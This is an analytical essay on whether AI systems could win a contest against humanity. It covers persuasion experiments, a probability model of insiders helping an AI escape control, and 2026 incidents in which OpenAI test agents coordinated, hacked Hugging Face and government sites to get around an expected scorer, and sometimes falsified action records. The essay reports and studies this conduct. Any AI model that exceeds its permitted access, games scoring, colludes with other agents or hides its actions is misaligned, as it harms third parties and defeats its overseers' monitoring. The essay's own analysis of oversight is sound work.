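The fourth experiment measured behavior by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Much of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI.

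Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

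### From a changed opinion to a collaborator

Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than helping an AI against other people. The participants had only just received the money, few people object to the cause, and they risked nothing by giving. A person who knowingly helped a hostile AI could lose a job, friends or freedom, and would usually have to overcome a reluctance to harm others. Many tasks would also outlast the effect of a single conversation. A recruit's family and colleagues might argue against helping, which nobody did in the experiments.

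A chatbot that someone talks to every day has more chances to influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. The chatbots in their experiments were also unfamiliar to the participants, whereas GPT-4o's defenders had often used it for months and trusted it. The experiments may therefore understate how much an AI could influence people already attached to it.

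An average shift of 13 points is also weak evidence of how many people an AI could recruit. The same average could come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a great deal, and an AI looking for collaborators would need people who moved a great deal. If one person in 100,000 agreed to help, ten million conversations would produce 100 recruits. But if one in 1,000 reported the approach, the same conversations would also produce 10,000 reports, and the first report would probably come long before the first recruit. An AI that needed secrecy would do better to hide its purpose or to start with people who had already shown sympathy, as the campaigners for GPT-4o did in public.

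### What collaborators do to a forecast

Thousands of campaigners could not save GPT-4o in February because a few people at OpenAI made the decision. Wu quotes a post by a member of OpenAI's technical staff who disagreed with the campaigners, calling GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoping it would die soon. But an employee who sided with a dangerous AI and had access to it might do more for it than all 6,270 accounts could from outside.

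Suppose 50 people could each let a dangerous AI escape its owner's control, and they decide independently. The AI would have a 0.8 probability of winning if at least one of them helps and a 0.2 probability if none does.

| Chance that each person helps | Chance that at least one of the 50 helps | AI's win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10% | 0.26 |
| 1% | 39% | 0.44 |
| 5% | 92% | 0.75 |

A forecaster who couldn't tell whether the chance per person was 0.2 percent or 5 percent would not know which side was more likely to win. The chance would be very hard to estimate beforehand, because people who meant to help the AI would lie about it, people it had deceived would have nothing to report, and others might not know what they would do until somebody tried to switch the AI off. OpenAI could see how much people used GPT-4o and still had to reverse its decision within days. The number of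 people who would help matters less if the AI is strong enough to win without them.

Requiring two people to approve anything dangerous would reduce the risk. If the 50 worked in 25 fixed pairs and each person had a 1 percent chance of helping the AI, the chance that both members of any pair would help would be only 0.25 percent. But this again assumes that people decide independently. Two colleagues who relied on the same AI for advice might both take its side.

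An AI that was plainly hurting people would probably have few collaborators. The campaigners valued GPT-4o for its kindness, and most would have little reason to defend an AI that killed. Sutton wants change to be voluntary. Workers could refuse obviously dangerous jobs, much as an open-source maintainer refused an AI agent's code in 2026, and people the AI had deceived could stop helping once they found out. People who depended on the AI would find it harder to stop. Others might join it out of fear, which was one reason Tlaxcala made peace with Cortés.

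The harm might not be clear in time, though. According to Wu, OpenAI said that GPT-5 had reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o, but the campaign continued. Its members could reasonably doubt that the warning applied to them, and some said the model had helped them through anxiety or depression. People could similarly disagree about early evidence against a far more dangerous AI. By the time they agreed, some collaborators might be unable to undo what they had done. Luna's shop workers can resign, but an engineer who had copied an AI to outside computers might not be able to recover every copy.

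## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and the divided response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents only on July 20. Several other companies and government agencies had similar surprises that year. The agents were not superhuman and do not seem to have been trying to gain power over people, but their victims were still in an undeclared contest. The following months tested whether companies and governments would act together once they knew about such attacks.

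### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can find and exploit security flaws. For the test, it turns off safeguards that its products have and runs the models on computers that should have no internet access. In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI lists several occasions when staff noticed something was wrong.

| Date | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
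|---|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and agents using the internet without permission | Leaders in charge of incidents still did not know about the messages in early July |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI shut the service down, added restrictions and resumed testing on July 7 |
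| July 16 | Hugging Face announced an attack by unknown agents | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19 | A new alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated but did not yet connect it with Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared what they had found | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and began to contain them |

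Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early entries as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The people with the authority to treat the agents' messages to each other as an emergency didn't know about them, although the people who investigated in June did. Rivalry between factions can't explain this failure, because OpenAI owned the computers where the early warnings appeared, so a world government could fail in the same way.

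The alert of July 19 concerned agents that had moved on to OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the earlier attack. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have had no alert to follow up, and the discovery would have depended on Hugging Face.

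Before then, Hugging Face had wondered in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable model that had none. Both guesses suggest a person misusing an AI, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The company reported the attack to law enforcement. On the day that OpenAI made the link, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still identified the attacker only as an AI agent system.

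The agents were much faster than the people investigating them. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running their own code on a Hugging Face machine. OpenAI identified the agents nine days after the attack began. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it, but people might not have nine days to identify a more capable AI.

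### The other intrusions

Other victims took longer to find out. On June 18, an OpenAI agent opened files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on September 10. These dates don't show whether OpenAI failed to notice what its agent had done, or noticed and didn't tell anyone. Better monitoring would fix only the first problem.

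Anthropic disclosed on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, that its models had breached three organizations during tests the company had set up wrongly. The tests went back to April, according to the news agency Anadolu. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) cites a later New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website between May and August. An official who saw one of these applications would have had little reason to suspect an AI, since people also leave forms unfinished.

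In September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents found keys for accessing data at the Department of Education but gathered only public information. In another case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity linked to its agents (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026).

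Some intrusions failed because one person was careful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the maintainer of a software project had rejected malicious code from an agent. The maintainer didn't have to know why the agent had submitted the code, or persuade anyone else that the agent was dangerous. Many defenses work like this and don't require humanity to agree on anything.

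### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) first said, on July 21, that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, writing that all the evidence pointed to models "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Five weeks later, two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gave a somewhat different account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

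Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the test's developers had included by mistake. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the test would accept, but they did not submit them because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. Hundreds of them attacked another company to get around this expected check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

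A forecaster who knew exactly how the scoring worked might therefore have predicted no attack. To foresee the attack, the forecaster would have needed to know about the agents' mistake and the messages that spread it. The agents were hard to predict partly because they were wrong, unlike Kasparov, whose moves are hard to predict because he sees more than the forecaster does.

Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task but thought it would help the group. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for others. Agents running on different models also worked together. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI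 sells. The agents did not act as a single unit, though. They duplicated work and sometimes got into conflicts, and one refused to take part because it considered another's behavior malicious.

These details make it easier to imagine AI systems acting together without anyone having planned it, but they are weaker evidence about a fight between AI and humanity. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood investigator Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents seemed to want to deceive people only rarely, and were trying to deceive a scorer. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". Perhaps neither side thought of this as a contest between people and AI.

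A superhuman AI that did want to deceive people would probably leave less evidence than these agents did. METR's investigators could read tens of thousands of messages in which the agents described what they were doing. Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their actions, which the investigators found in about 7 percent of the transcripts they studied. All the examples they noticed were small tests, but they admit they could have missed more skillful ones. Future investigators might be unable to trust the records they depend on.

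### What outsiders could see

Separate companies and evaluators brought out facts that one body might have missed or kept to itself. Those outside OpenAI had less information than it did, but they also had less reason to keep quiet. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved. METR corrected OpenAI's account of what the agents wanted. Transluce, another AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon wrote about it.

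Rivalry between AI developers helped the victim in another way. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The model helped it go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. If a single authority had offered everyone the same restricted model, Hugging Face would have had to wait for an exception. The same freedom would also help an attacker, since anyone can download GLM-5.2.

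The investigators from METR and Redwood were less independent of OpenAI than Hugging Face was. OpenAI chose the period they could study, June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how it had handled the incident, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. When the report came out, Fortune (2026) also drew attention to the narrow date range.

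METR acknowledged that if its report embarrassed OpenAI, other companies might not invite investigators after their own incidents. It says this pressure affected some of its judgment calls in drafting and editing, but that it stands by the conclusions. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to look at more data, which led them to revise their findings considerably. In late July, before this investigation began, METR had called for independent investigations that would also look into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder notes that a full investigation of that kind could take weeks or months.

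The value of such observers depends on how they get access. Suppose four observers each have a 30 percent chance of uncovering a hidden incident. If they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent. If the developer must first give permission to all four as a group, and does so half the time, the chance falls to 38 percent. Adding more observers could never raise it above 50 percent.

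A united humanity could avoid that limit by giving inspectors a legal right to enter. It could also do worse than today's divided world if the same authority built the AI, inspected it and decided what to publish. The benefit comes from having observers whom the developer can't silence. Rival companies and governments provide some of these observers without anyone planning it, but a single government could also create them, just as many countries keep their air accident investigators separate from airlines.

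### A slowdown that everyone endorsed

On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing for slower and better supervised development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

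Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, disagreed. He suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. A company can be careful without waiting for others, but neither Meta's delay nor the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which bound nobody, did anything to stop another company from continuing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) warned that the companies would find it harder to put their agreement into practice.

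Antitrust law was one obstacle to a united response. American law prohibits many agreements between competitors to hold back a product, because they can harm customers. Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, while Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) that both statements soon became evidence in a suit by four consumers, who claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow AI down. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) explains that the alleged agreement could have harmed people who pay for the companies' services.

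Critics also doubted the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, described Amodei's later proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. These suspicions are reasonable, since a cartel might also claim to be slowing down for everyone's safety. An AI that wanted to keep people divided could use these existing doubts instead of inventing new ones.

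Between September and December, two companies slowed themselves down. OpenAI announced on September 25 that it had paused training of its latest models, its second halt in three months, after its research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause must have started about five days before the announcement. On October 23, OpenAI described the restart, along with new flaws that its own agents had found when it asked them to try to break out.

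OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when the fixes were good enough. The day before OpenAI described the restart, METR and Redwood said a review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this, and nobody outside OpenAI could have extended the pause until they did.

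Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow a particular incident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on November 30 Amodei postponed the first stage of training for the next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and related work, although smaller research projects continued. It had raised $81.3 billion in its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier. The delay is some evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote, because a company that only wanted to burden smaller rivals could have asked for new laws without delaying its own model.

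More independent parties make detection easier but restraint harder. One observer is enough to reveal a hidden incident, but a slowdown fails if any leading company keeps going. In the table, each observer has a 30 percent chance of noticing an incident, each company has a 70 percent chance of keeping its promise to pause, and all act independently.

| Number of observers or companies | Chance that at least one observer notices | Chance that every company pauses |
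|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

A law could increase the probabilities in the last column. If the threat of penalties raised each company's reliability from 70 to 97 percent, the chance that four companies would all pause would rise from 0.24 to 0.89. Amodei wrote on November 30 that only a legal requirement could ensure that everyone complied.

### What the governments agreed to

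President Trump refused to impose a slowdown. He said in late September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes," since it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. American officials give much the same reason in *AI 2027*. China was a more familiar danger to Trump than AI, and a slowdown would have helped China.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" for the whole technology. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team and then independent auditors would check the controls, and a committee of each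 company's board would review the results.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". Even the treaties among Napoleon's enemies usually specified how many troops each ruler would provide, and some of those rulers still changed sides. A company that broke the accord might lose its reputation or annoy the president, which could matter a great deal to a government contractor. But no court could use the accord alone to order the company to stop training a model.

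The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, has also opened an investigation into several of these companies and can demand documents and testimony. In early October, Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027. Clayton said on October 17 that companies are responsible if their products hack a website. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the task force is to consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force can't replace enforced rules.

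A reporting duty would help in cases like the Medicare files if the developer knew about the incident and kept quiet. It would not have helped much in early July, when the responsible leaders at OpenAI didn't know what their colleagues had seen. The duty would work better if it also gave companies a reason to look for incidents. For example, the government could impose a much larger penalty for an incident that somebody else discovered first.

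The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its aims included sharing good ways to test advanced models and setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their summit in Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump also rejected any "globalist regulation" of the technology at the summit.

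| Step | Whom it bound | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay and the replies to it | nobody, apart from promises to admit evaluators | nobody outside the companies |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| White House accord | six companies, by their own promise | no court or agency |
| US-China dialogue | two governments, to talk | neither could compel the other |
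| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic | Anthropic |

On November 30 the companies asked again for outside limits. Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws or real enforcement. It also reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. The companies contain factions, and the more cautious factions may be able to delay a release before any government acts.

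Eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature, and the incidents had done limited harm. Governments that did little after unfinished visa forms and a breach that Hugging Face contained might do much more after a disaster that killed people. Their response is therefore a better test of how they would treat an AI that kept each incident small than of how they would treat one that openly attacked them. In Che and colleagues' model, a bystander stays out when an attack looks like somebody else's problem, and each of these incidents could look like one company's mistake.

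The warning channel between Washington and Beijing would have to handle a harder version of the July incident. Suppose American AI agents had attacked a Chinese state laboratory instead of Hugging Face, and Chinese officials had called on July 17 to ask who was responsible. OpenAI could honestly have replied that it knew of no connection, and China would have had to decide whether to believe it. OpenAI would not have learned that its answer was wrong until three days later.
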